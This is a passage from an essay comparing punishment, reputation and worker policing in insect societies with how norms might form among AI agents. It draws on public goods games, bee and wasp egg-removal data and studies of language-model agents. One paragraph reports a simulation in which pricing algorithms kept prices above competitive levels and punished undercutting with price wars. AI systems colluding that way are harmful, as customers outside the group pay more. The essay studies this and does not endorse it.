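# Punishment, reputation and policing in animal societies as tests of norms among AI agents

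## Cheating and enforcement among animals and AI agents

In biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits other individuals, and it occurs at every level of life from bacteria to human towns. It always leaves room for *cheating*, an act that benefits the actor and lowers the payoff of its partners or its group, compared with the cooperative act available. Many animal societies keep cheating rare by making it unprofitable. For instance, honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid, and some powerful monkeys break up fights in their group. A similar problem now arises among AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages or running code. They are now usually built on a language model, a system that learned to produce text by predicting it. When agents with different goals share a resource or trade with each other, some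 of them may gain by cheating the rest.

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. Four players hold 10 tokens each, and each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, whatever each gave. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player ends with 16. If everyone keeps everything, each ends with 10. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the pot grows from 30 to 48 and each player receives 12. The contributors end with 12, and the free-rider, who kept the original 10, ends with 22.

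If a player gives *c* tokens and the group gives *C* in total, that player ends with 10 − *c* + 0.4*C*. Each token given is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver, so a player ends with more by keeping tokens, whatever the others do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language-model agents in games of this kind, states the general rule that as long as the multiplier is smaller than the number of players, the Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by switching alone) is for everyone to give nothing.

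Researchers have run the same game with people and with AI agents. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, male volunteers from a German university played in groups of four with 20 units each. This doubles the numbers above, so a lone free-rider earns 44 and each contributor earns 24. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four instances of one language model play 20 rounds, with 10 new points each per round. They note that people's contributions commonly fall over repeated rounds, because contributors see free-riders earning more and cut back.

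### What counts as enforcement

A free-rider among three contributors is 6 tokens better off than it would be by giving. To change what pays, the others have to take away more than those 6 tokens, or stop playing with the free-rider. Biologists count both as *enforcement*. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, define it as any action that evolves, at least partly, because it reduces selfish behaviour inside a cooperating group or pair. They also give a formal version. Let *z* stand for how selfishly a given partner behaves, and β for how much that partner's behaviour matters to the actor. The selfishness the actor experiences is the sum over all its partners,

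*y*(*a*) = Σ β(*a*) · *z*(*a*),

where *a* is the actor's investment in enforcement. If *y* falls as *a* rises, the actor is enforcing cooperation.

Suppose a contributor in the four-player game has three partners who matter equally (β = 1/3 each). One partner keeps everything (*z* = 1) and two give everything (*z* = 0), so *y* is 1/3. If the contributor drops the free-rider and keeps playing with the other two, the free-rider's β and *y* both fall to zero. If the contributor instead fines the free-rider until it gives half its tokens, *z* falls to 1/2 and *y* to 1/6. Ågren and colleagues call dropping a bad partner "partner choice" and changing its behaviour "partner manipulation".

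The word "evolves" in their definition excludes actions that reduce selfishness purely as a side effect. AI agents need a looser verb, since a programmer may have written the rule or training may have produced it. A definition that covers both animals and AI agents is an action that *exists* at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour.

*Punishment* is narrower. The usual definition comes from Clutton-Brock and Parker. Raihani and Bshary (2019) set out its three parts in *Punishment*. One individual cheats, giving its partner a lower payoff than another available action would have. The harmed individual accepts a temporary loss in order to reduce the cheat's payoff. The cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher, who gains overall. Their examples include the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish but prefers the clients' protective mucus.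 When a male and a female clean a client together and the female bites the client, the male chases her. Raihani and Bshary insist on the punisher's temporary loss because it is the puzzling part. Harming a cheat takes effort, so it needs some later return to explain it, whereas withholding help is easy to explain.

*Policing* is enforcement by group members who suppress cheating or conflict among others, either by undoing its gains or by intervening. The standard case is the honeybees' egg-eating. *Partner choice* means leaving, avoiding or selecting partners according to how they behave. A bumblebee that finds too little nectar in a plant may leave, remember the plant and not return. *Reputation* is information about an individual's past conduct that changes how others treat it. *Social norms and superorganisms* (Powell, 2023) describes a very simple version in some queenless ants, where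 an individual that feigns high rank can be sprayed with a secretion that marks it as an offender, and low-ranking workers then attack it together. A *sanction* is any loss imposed in response to a breach, such as a fine, an attack, exclusion or removal.

Engelhardt and Taborsky agreed that enforcement is central to cooperation but published a comment against defining it broadly. According to the reply by Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020), they objected that the broad use departs from ordinary speech and blurs the difference between manipulating a partner by harming it and by helping it. Engelhardt and Taborsky's own everyday definition was manipulation by force that benefits the actor at the receiver's expense. Ågren and colleagues point out that a wolf eating a deer would meet this definition, as would a tapeworm. On harm and help, they give the example of a host that can either feed useful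 gut microbes or poison useless ones. The useful strains come to dominate either way.

The reply is right about the word. It is less convincing about harm and help, because the microbe example concerns which strains multiply, and no single microbe has to change its behavior. Individuals that learn can also retaliate. Raihani and Bshary report that punishing people in experiments often provokes retaliation where theory predicted cooperation, and a reward carries no such risk. The broad word is therefore useful for the whole category, provided the writer specifies which kind is meant.

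Ågren and colleagues defined enforcement broadly because they wanted one term for everything from the silencing of parasitic DNA to the sanctions that fig trees apply to wasps. Among close relatives, natural selection can favour helping directly, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Biologists measure this by *relatedness*, written *r*, the degree to which two individuals share genes beyond the population average. Selection cannot favour helping between unrelated partners in this way, and they argue that enforcement matters most in those partnerships.

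### When a regularity is a norm

Enforcement can take place between just two partners, whereas a norm involves a community. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) defines a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained when individuals stick to it because of how others respond to conformity and deviance. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same pool because of thirst and geography, their conformity is not socially maintained. The social response may be negative (attack, exclusion, retaliation by the victim) or positive (inclusion, status, teaching), and it need not be deliberate. If an odd act merely confuses the neighbours and they then avoid the odd individual, their avoidance still gives that individual a reason to conform.

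Plain copying does not qualify as a norm, but the two are hard to tell apart in the field. Researchers taught groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either pink or blue corn. Monkeys that moved into a group with the opposite preference switched colours, although both were available. They may have been following a norm about food, or they may equally have reasonably guessed that the locals knew which corn was good.

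The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) sorts the sceptics' case into two objections. The psychological objection is that following a norm takes capacities that probably only humans have, such as thinking of oneself and others as a "we" with joint commitments, or having beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. The behavioural objection is that creatures with norms should punish offenders who have harmed somebody else, and the evidence that animals do this is mixed at best.

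Westra and colleagues answer that theorists disagree about the psychology behind *human* norms, so there is no agreed capacity that animals could be said to lack. Some theorists posit an innate system for learning rules, some derive norms from shared intentions, and others think ordinary reinforcement learning is enough. Westra and colleagues compare this dispute with the 1990s debate over animal culture, when sceptics held that culture required teaching and imitation. Research progressed once biologists defined culture by what groups do and left the mechanism for later. They have since described traditions in species from chimpanzees to fruit flies. According to the encyclopedia entry, people may be less eager to punish as bystanders than laboratory games suggested, and the practice varies considerably between cultures.

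The behavioural definition includes some unexpected cases. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat swarm-mates that fail to march. Eating the laggards is a reaction to non-conformity, so the march seems to be a normative regularity. Westra and colleagues accept this because they hold that norms can rest on very simple dispositions as well as on rich ones.

Powell also rejects psychological criteria but draws the boundary in a different place. On her account a norm requires policing in a special, narrow sense: many against one, by a community or its designated enforcers, regardless of the offender's rank, the enforcer's own interest or their kinship. An animal that objects only when it is the victim is looking after itself. This rules out most of the usual candidates. Lions do not retaliate against pride members that hang back from a fight. A chimpanzee that adopts the local way of cracking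 nuts may do so without anyone caring. The male cleaner wrasse loses a client when his partner bites, so his chase is self-interested, and there is no wider community behind him. (The encyclopedia entry calls the same chase arguably the clearest evidence of third-party punishment in animals, which shows how much turns on the definition.)

For Powell, that leaves the social insects. Low-ranking workers in various ants, bees and wasps destroy eggs laid by other workers, control which larvae can become queens, and attack individuals that feign rank. She answers the objection that insects run on fixed programmes and choose nothing by arguing that human norm-following is also partly innate, and that insect behaviour is more flexible than its reputation suggests. She offers the term "functional social norms" to those who would prefer another word for what insects have. Her positive reason for comparing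 insects with humans is convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera eyes separately, and nobody takes that different history as a reason to deny that an octopus sees. In her view, humans and insects also reached very high levels of cooperation separately, and both used policing to do so.

This argument has a weak point. Ågren and colleagues attribute worker policing partly to low relatedness among workers, which gives each worker a genetic interest in stopping the others from breeding. A worker may destroy eggs without regard to whose they are, as Powell says, and her lineage may still benefit. Whether this impartial behavior evolved because of that benefit is a separate and disputed question.

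### Extending the definition to AI agents

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, apply the approach of Westra and colleagues to AI. They argue that searching for human-like psychology in a language model can find only norms that arise in a human-like way, and there may be none. They split social maintenance into three measurable parts. First, agents must be able to affect one another, which an observer can estimate as the information flowing from one agent's actions to another's. Second, each agent must have a *stake*, something it acts as if it cares about. This means only that its behaviour changes when that thing is threatened, and implies nothing about feelings. Third, agents must be able to affect each other's stakes through reward or punishment.

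They then add a requirement that Westra and colleagues do not have. A norm must be one of several possible equilibria, so that similar communities in similar conditions could settle on different behaviour. The definition gives three tests:

1. Regularity. Does variation in the behaviour shrink across the population?
2. Social maintenance. Take away the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes. Does the regularity disappear? If it persists, it may still be a norm that the same community once enforced and has since internalised. If the community never enforced it, it is not a norm.
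3. Multiple equilibria. Run the system many times from similar starts. Does it settle in different places?

The third test exists because of cases like high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals. On the route between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon reduced it to 8.5. The race is social, since no firm would buy speed without competitors, and each firm's speed reduces the others' profits. Yet every market with continuous trading moves toward the fastest speed that technology allows. A market of slow firms would last only until one of them invested in speed, and no firm can sanction another for being fast. Anagnou and Salge call this *social scaffolding*, meaning that the structure of the interaction fixes the outcome. The race disappears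 if the exchange changes that structure, for example by collecting orders and auctioning them in batches.

In a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, learning algorithms set prices in an artificial market. They kept prices above the competitive level, which would cost customers money, and punished any undercutting with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical parameters, depending on each run's history. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, so a norm among agents is not necessarily good for people outside the group.

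The public goods game shows how sanctions create the extra equilibria. Suppose that contributors each take 3 tokens from anyone who keeps everything. A free-rider among three contributors now ends with 22 − 9 = 13, less than the 16 from giving, so universal giving is stable. In a group where nobody gives and nobody fines, however, a lone giver ends with 4 instead of 10, so universal keeping is stable too. (If fining is costly, somebody must still have a reason to do it, and this little calculation leaves that out.)

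Language-model agents have already passed all three tests, though weakly. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a naming game with populations of 24 agents. In randomly matched pairs, each agent picked a name from a pool of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Populations converged on a shared name, which varied between runs, though some names won more often than expected by chance. A follow-up by Flint and colleagues found that above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. By the third test, a convention can therefore be a norm in a small population and social scaffolding in a large one. Anagnou and Salge stress another limit, which is that the experimenters had told the agents to maximise points. The study therefore shows that such agents can sustain a norm when given a stake, but not what they would care about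 unprompted.

The multiple-equilibria requirement rightly excludes the marching crickets, if every swarm ends up marching, but it may exclude too much. Almost all human societies prohibit battery, and a prohibition that every community reaches would count as scaffolding however fiercely people enforced it. So would egg-policing, Powell's best example, in any bee species where all colonies do it. The maintenance test matters more for judging whether cooperation among AI agents will last. If cooperation collapses once agents can no longer reward or punish each other, it depended on enforcement, whatever one calls it. The multiple-equilibria test instead indicates whether a small push at the start could have led the group to a different outcome.

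### What an AI agent carries from one encounter to the next

An animal that is bitten or chased remembers the experience, but an AI agent may not. In an encounter, an agent draws on its weights, its context and, in some cases, stored memory. The weights are the numbers that training has set inside the model. They hold the agent's general dispositions, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context is the text the model is given at the moment, including instructions, messages and the record of earlier moves. Stored memory consists of files or a database that the agent writes to and that the software later feeds back into the context.

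Small choices about what goes into an agent's context can determine whether enforcement is possible. After each round, Long and Teplica added only the group's total contribution and the model's own earnings to its context. With four players, a contributor could infer that somebody was free-riding, but not who. In the naming game, each agent saw only its own last five interactions. Other experiments start every trial with a fresh prompt, so agents cannot respond to conduct in earlier trials.

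The *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its goal, can also copy or restart it, which nobody can do with a wrasse. Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition of punishment requires the cheat to behave better afterwards. Punishment can have this effect on an AI agent only if a record of it reaches the agent's context or memory, or if a developer retrains the weights. If the operator restarts the agent without that record, the lesson is lost. Excluding one copy does little if the operator can start another with the same dispositions and a clean history. But a lesson written into a memory that all copies share would reach them all at once, which is impossible in animals.

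AI agents also differ from animals in what they have at stake. Anagnou and Salge point out that language models do not metabolise and have no stake in their own continuation. They act as if they care about things because of the text they are given ("maximise your points") or because of their training, which draws on human behaviour in the data and the responses that developers rewarded. Experiments are needed to show whether threatening these apparent stakes changes what an agent does or only produces an apology.

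### What animal evidence can and cannot establish

Animal cases can show that a condition matters, and the best evidence comes from comparing related species and from experiments that interfere with behaviour. Ågren and colleagues cite groups of related fig species in which those with more effective enforcement have more cooperative wasps, and groups of related bee, wasp and ant species in which the same is true of workers. They also warn that enforcement is hardest to see where it works best, because hardly any animals cheat, so biologists have to induce cheating to observe it. When experimenters stopped helper birds from helping in the superb fairy-wren, the breeding males punished them. Such findings identify what enforcement depends on, including whether group members can detect a cheat, whether they meet it again, and how much of a burden enforcement is to them. None of these conditions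 is specific to animals, and Powell's convergence argument, if it holds, gives some reason to think they carry over between very different kinds of agent.

The evolution of policing in honeybees is not evidence that AI agents will police each other. Natural selection favored enforcement in honeybees because it helped enforcers or their relatives leave more descendants. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to produce responses that people prefer, and neither process necessarily rewards a model for keeping other models honest. Anagnou and Salge note that human concern for reputation arguably evolved because it benefited people whose peers could punish or exclude them, whereas a model learns statistical patterns of that concern and may conform even when it has nothing at risk. To test whether a condition that matters for bees also matters for a group of AI agents, researchers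 would have to remove it from that group and observe the result. This should be easier than with bees: Anagnou and Salge suggest reconstructing a deployed system from its logs and replaying it with the channels of reward and punishment cut.

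## How insect colonies stop workers from reproducing

In colonies of bees, ants and wasps, the best-studied form of cheating is egg-laying by workers. Workers of most species cannot mate, but they keep functional ovaries. In these insects, a fertilised egg has two sets of chromosomes and becomes a female, while an unfertilised egg has one set and becomes a male, a system called *haplodiploidy*. A worker that has never mated can therefore produce sons, in competition with the queen, who is usually her mother.

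When workers lay eggs, the colony loses some of their work. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) collects the evidence. In queenless nests of the prairie yellowjacket, a wasp, observers never saw laying workers forage. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced only 50% to 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen, although the loss of the queen may explain part of that shortfall. The extra eggs don't benefit the colony, because food limits how many larvae it can raise. About five workers could lay enough eggs for a honeybee colony to rear 50 males a day.

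### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, states when natural selection favours an act that helps a relative but reduces the actor's own reproduction. The condition is *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the reproductive success the actor loses, *B* is the reproductive success the recipient gains and *r* is their relatedness. The rule also applies to policing. A worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for one of the queen's, so she replaces a nephew with a brother. If this barely reduces her own reproduction, selection favours it when the brother carries more of her genes than the nephew would.

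Half of a worker's genes come from her mother and half from her father. Her brother has no father and receives a random half of the mother's genes, so on average he shares half of the genes the worker got from their mother, or 0.25 of her total. Her son carries 0.5 of her genes. Two workers with the same father share all of the genes they got from him, because he had only one set, and half of those they got from their mother, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Workers with different fathers share only the 0.25 from their mother.

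If the queen mates with *n* unrelated males and each fathers an equal share of the workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*n*, and their average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/*n*. A sister passes half of her genes to her son, so a worker's average relatedness to that nephew is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

| Queen's mates | Sister | Sister's son | Brother | Own son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
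| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker that replaces a nephew with a brother loses 0.125 in relatedness. With two males the swap makes no difference, and with ten the worker gains 0.10. Relatedness alone therefore favors policing when the queen has mated with more than two males. But a worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 however many males the queen has mated with. Each worker would do best by laying eggs herself and destroying everyone else's, so she has a reason to cheat as well as a reason to police.

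### Experiments on egg removal

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which made the honeybee the obvious species in which to look for worker policing. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher compared the survival of male eggs laid by queens and by workers. They took the worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies and moved the eggs into test colonies that had a queen. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

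The loss of more than half the queen's eggs was mostly due to the experimental method, in which experimenters moved the eggs with forceps, usually into unrelated colonies. *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* followed untouched eggs. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers. Within three days, the queen had replaced 85% and 61% of those losses, respectively.

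In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) showed that workers lay eggs in normal colonies too. A new egg carries its mother's version of a certain enzyme for about a day. Visscher chose four colonies whose queens had a version that most of their daughters lacked, and tested nearly 2,000 male eggs. Workers had laid an estimated 2.75% of the eggs he collected at two-hour intervals, but only 0.29% of those he left overnight. From the speed of removal, he estimated that workers had laid about 7% of all male eggs, though his data fit anything from 4% to 14%. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

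In the review *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject the objection that worker-laid eggs are often dead and the bees removing them are merely cleaning up. Honeybees leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and worker-laid eggs are generally viable, since queenless colonies of most species raise large batches of workers' sons.

If policing discourages laying, fewer workers should lay in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, using the honeybee and nine wasps, the only species with all the necessary data. They defined effectiveness as one minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs. They counted a worker as reproductive if dissection showed an egg cell at least half the size of a mature egg. Their figures are as follows, ordered by effectiveness:

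| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Laying workers, queen present | Laying workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
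| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

The share of workers that laid eggs fell as the effectiveness of policing rose, with a correlation of −0.94 that held after a correction for shared ancestry. When a queen is present, closely related workers lay more, the reverse of what would be expected from Hamilton's rule if workers chose freely. This is because low relatedness favours policing, which outweighs the direct effect of relatedness on laying. In queenless colonies, where policing stops, closely related workers lay less, as expected.

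Ten species is a small sample, and the paper wasp differs so much from the others that it must strongly influence the result. The last two columns also suggest that deterrence varies between species. In the four species that remove at least 98% of worker-laid eggs, the share of workers that lay eggs rises at least fourfold when the queen is gone. In the Norwegian and Saxon wasps, which remove 94% and 87%, that share barely changes.

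### How removing the gain becomes a deterrent

Eating a worker's egg removes her gain from cheating but does not injure her, and she may lay another an hour later. Egg-eating is therefore policing but not punishment. In some ponerine ant species, however, nestmates harm laying workers by attacking them, which can make the workers' ovaries shrink.

Removing the gain from laying eggs can still deter workers through natural selection, without any individual bee having to learn or fear anything. If nestmates eat nearly all worker-laid eggs, a worker that develops her ovaries gives up useful work for almost no sons, so over many generations selection favours workers that do not try to reproduce. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call this restraint *acquiescence*.

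To measure the deterrent, one needs to know how many workers would lay without it. The models look for a *stable share* of laying workers, at which a worker does equally well by laying or by working. Take a large colony with *e* laying workers and *w* working ones. A worker that switches to laying wins about 1/*e* of the places for males and fills them with sons instead of average males. She also withdraws her labour, which costs the colony about 1/*w* of its output of males and new queens. The two sides balance when

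(1/*e*)(*r*ₛ − *r*ₘ) = (1/*w*)(*r*_f + *r*ₘ),

where *r*ₛ, *r*ₘ and *r*_f are her relatedness to her sons, to the colony's average male and to its new queens. These values also weight each sex by its contribution to later generations. If workers produce nearly all the males, the weighting doubles the male values in the earlier table, so that a son counts as 1 and a nephew counts the same as a sister, *r*. The stable share then reduces to (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). That is 14% of workers when the queen has mated once, 33% when she has mated twice and 54% when she has mated ten times.

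In a queenless colony, the same reasoning gives shares of 1 − *r*, or 25%, 50% and 70%. These are higher because the colony can no longer rear new queens, so a worker that stops working does it less harm. The end of policing is therefore only part of the reason laying jumps after a queen dies.

The model predicts that 70% of workers in queenless honeybee colonies will lay eggs, but the observed share is close to 40%. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe that share as near the predicted 54%, but 54% is the prediction for colonies with a queen and no policing. The model also overestimates the share for the common wasp (50% predicted, 30% observed), though it ranks species in roughly the right order. One likely reason for the overestimates is the assumption that colony output falls in proportion to the number of laying workers. If output falls faster, the stable share of laying workers is lower.

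The model also gives the removal rate at which no worker gains by laying. Let *S* be the survival of a worker's eggs relative to the queen's, *N* the number of workers, and *q* the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one from a laying worker. When nobody else is laying, a worker gains by starting if

(*S*/*q*)(0.5 − 0.25) > (1/*N*)(0.25 + *r*).

Laying eggs benefits a worker if the value of replacing a few brothers with sons exceeds the value of the brothers and sisters that the colony fails to rear without her labour. In a hornet colony with 400 workers, laying stops being beneficial once nestmates remove 97.7% of the workers' eggs. In a honeybee colony, the threshold is 99.8%, because one bee's labour hardly matters among about 35,000 workers.

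Measured removal in honeybees falls short of that. Wenseleers and Ratnieks list three estimates, from experiments of different lengths and from the parentage of adult males, all between 97.7% and 98.5%. With 98.4% in the inequality, the first worker to lay gains about ten times what she loses. Yet only seven workers in 10,000 have active ovaries. In this model, egg-eating explains why workers would lay less, but not why their restraint is so extreme. A laying worker may harm her colony by more than the loss of her own labour, or the attacks on laying workers that observers have reported in honeybees may add to the deterrent.

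### The case for colony efficiency

The relatedness explanation predicts that workers will leave each other's eggs alone when the queen has mated only once. Hammond and Keller (2004) tested this in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, using genetic data on the parentage of males in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. They found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced, and the trend was slightly opposite to the prediction. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, but in 30 of those they still produced fewer than 10% of the males.

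Hammond and Keller proposed instead that policing protects the colony's output. Unchecked laying wastes labour and fills the nest with larvae that the workers cannot feed, so a worker can gain by preventing it even when she is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers. In the European hornet, for example, queens mostly mate once, yet workers destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs. Hammond and Keller also suspected that the earlier literature was biased, because researchers who favoured the relatedness explanation had looked for policing mainly in species whose queens mate with several males.

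Ratnieks and Wenseleers responded to Hammond and Keller with data from 90 species. Workers produced on average 0.14% of adult males in species where they were more related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more related to other workers' sons. The larger sample matters because workers were more related to other workers' sons in all but seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species. After correction for shared ancestry, their simplest comparison between the two kinds of species rested on three independent data points.

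The two explanations are compatible, since Hamilton's rule includes both relatedness and benefit. For a rough calculation, take a colony that rears equal numbers of males and new queens, and ignore the weighting for later generations. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness to one new queen and one worker's son adds up to 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. If policing replaces the worker's son with a queen's son, the total is 1.0, so policing is favoured only if it raises the colony's output by more than 12.5%. If the queen has mated with ten males, the totals are 0.45 without policing and 0.55 with it, so policing is favoured even if output does not change. This fits the data, which show that workers' sons are almost absent where relatedness favours policing and vary widely in number where it does not. At one extreme, *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*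 reports that workers produce most of that species' males.

Workers of the Cape honeybee, an unusual South African subspecies, can lay *female* eggs without mating. A worker is as closely related to her sisters' daughters as to the queen's, so policing brings her no gain in relatedness. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that Cape workers police anyway. Efficiency could explain this, or the habit may have survived from ancestors with ordinary reproduction.

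*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that Florida carpenter ant workers leave worker-laid eggs alone in young colonies and police them only once the colony is large. Relatedness stays constant as the colony grows, so it cannot explain the change. If efficiency were the reason, policing should appear in small colonies first, because an idle worker harms them most. Workers in young colonies do not seem to lay eggs, so there may be nothing to police.

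### Control over who becomes a queen

A female larva can also gain by cheating. A queen leaves far more offspring than a worker can, so a larva free to choose would often develop into a queen, and the colony would then have too few workers. In the models, the stable share of larvae choosing to become queens is 20% when the mother has mated once and 56% when she has mated ten times, but the actual share in honeybees is about 0.01%.

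Adult honeybees use food to control which larvae become queens. They raise queens in a few large cells on a rich diet called royal jelly, and larvae in the small cells never receive enough of it to become queens. This is stronger control than egg-eating because it takes away the ability to cheat.

In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, adults cannot influence whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker, because the two castes are the same size and each larva grows up in a sealed cell with a similar supply of food. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks cite data in which 5% to 14% of females develop into queens, and a later review gives a figure of up to 20%. A colony needs one or two new queens a year, and workers kill the rest soon after they emerge.

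The killing does not stop the overproduction of queens, because every *Melipona* queen grows up in an ordinary cell. Workers have no separately raised queens to prefer, so when the colony needs a new queen, it must take one of these females.

In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers rear full-sized queens in large cells, but some larvae in ordinary cells develop into dwarf queens instead of workers. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens reared but only 22% of those that head a colony. From these figures, Wenseleers and colleagues calculate that a dwarf's chance of heading a colony is 4.6% of a normal queen's. Only 0.6% of larvae in ordinary cells become dwarf queens. Dwarfs also lay fewer eggs, so the killing of these queens is not the only deterrent.

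### Where policing breaks down

Policing most often breaks down after the queen dies. If the colony cannot replace her, workers have no more queen's sons to favour, and eating a worker's egg only makes room for another worker's egg. Workers then normally stop policing, many lay eggs, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out. However, Châline (2004) reports a hopelessly queenless honeybee colony in which policing continued.

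In the Asian honeybee *Apis cerana*, workers lay less than 1% of the male brood while a queen is present, according to *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population of Apis cerana*. But some workers enter unrelated queenless colonies and lay eggs, which the workers there don't remove. Bumblebee queens police their workers themselves, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

Cheats can also evolve eggs that escape policing. In rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, many workers lay eggs and their nestmates leave the eggs in place. One lineage of Cape honeybees lives as a parasite. Its workers enter colonies of a neighbouring African subspecies and lay eggs that the hosts do not remove, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. These eggs develop into females, so the invaders produce more laying workers like themselves. The hosts still police their own nestmates, but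 their policing depends on a signal that the parasites may have evolved to copy.

Living with worker-laid eggs can make ant workers less likely to destroy them. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024), researchers kept groups of carpenter ant workers without a queen and gave them only queen-laid eggs, only worker-laid eggs or no eggs. At the start, all groups destroyed almost every worker-laid egg within a day. By week nine, 76.7% of worker-laid eggs survived in the groups that had lived with such eggs, compared with 24.0% in the groups given queen-laid eggs and 17.9% in those given none. Policing in this species is therefore partly learned. If worker-laid eggs became common in a nest, the ants might start to accept them, and policing would then weaken when the colony most needed it. Nobody has yet shown this in an intact colony.

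Finally, the insects that police others may also be competing to reproduce. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight undisturbed colonies with infrared cameras for 16 hours each. Workers laid about half of all male eggs. Within 16 hours, 91% of the 237 worker-laid eggs were gone, compared with 4% of the 222 queen-laid eggs. The queen and the workers did about equal shares of the policing when colonies were weighted equally. Other workers also stopped 14% of 299 attempts to lay eggs, and the queen stopped 6%.

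In five of the 54 attacks on laying workers, the attacker had just laid an egg herself. Tree wasp queens usually mate once, so relatedness gives workers no reason to police. Empty cells are scarce, however, and a worker that stops a rival from laying or eats her egg keeps a cell free for her own. Wenseleers and colleagues call this hypothesis "corrupt worker policing". The evidence for it is thin, because all five attacks happened in the two colonies where workers laid most, and none of the five was a case of egg-eating. The later review does report that policing workers lay eggs themselves in some other species. Even if tree wasp workers police for this reason, policing has its usual effect on the colony, because they almost never touch the queen's eggs. Only about 10% of adult males are workers' sons.

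### Conditions for effective policing

The insect evidence supports five conditions, some more firmly than others.

1. *The police gain when the cheat fails.* The gain can come from relatedness, from the colony's output or from a freed cell. Impartial motives are unnecessary, but when the gain disappears, as it does after a queen's death, policing usually goes with it.
2. *The police can reach the cheating before it pays off.* Honeybees have about three days, because they do not distinguish workers' sons from queens' sons once the eggs have hatched. In the tree wasp, half of the worker-laid eggs were gone within 40 minutes. A sealed *Melipona* cell closes this window completely.
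3. *The police can tell cheating from legitimate behaviour, and a legitimate alternative exists.* A honeybee colony can afford a few mistakes because the queen refills most of the emptied cells. Copied signals and long exposure to worker-laid eggs both undermine the distinction.
4. *Removal is close to certain, if it is to deter as well as clean up.* The tree wasp shows that policing can eliminate most of the gains from cheating while cheating stays common. This condition rests on a model that fits the numbers only loosely, and on ten species.
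5. *The number of police grows with the group.* Queens police effectively only in small colonies, such as those of the tree wasp, which averaged 104 workers. Researchers have not found queen policing in honeybees or common wasps, whose colonies contain thousands of workers, and there the workers do all of it.

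## Shared interests among AI agents and copies of one model

In an insect colony, relatedness determines how much one insect's reproduction counts for another in natural selection. Among AI agents, the extent to which one agent's goal includes the other agents' payoffs is a closer equivalent of relatedness than shared weights are. Identical twins share an evolutionary interest, but two copies of one model, though just as alike, need not share any interest. They may bid against each other for the same flat on behalf of rival buyers, while models from three different developers work on one project for one company.

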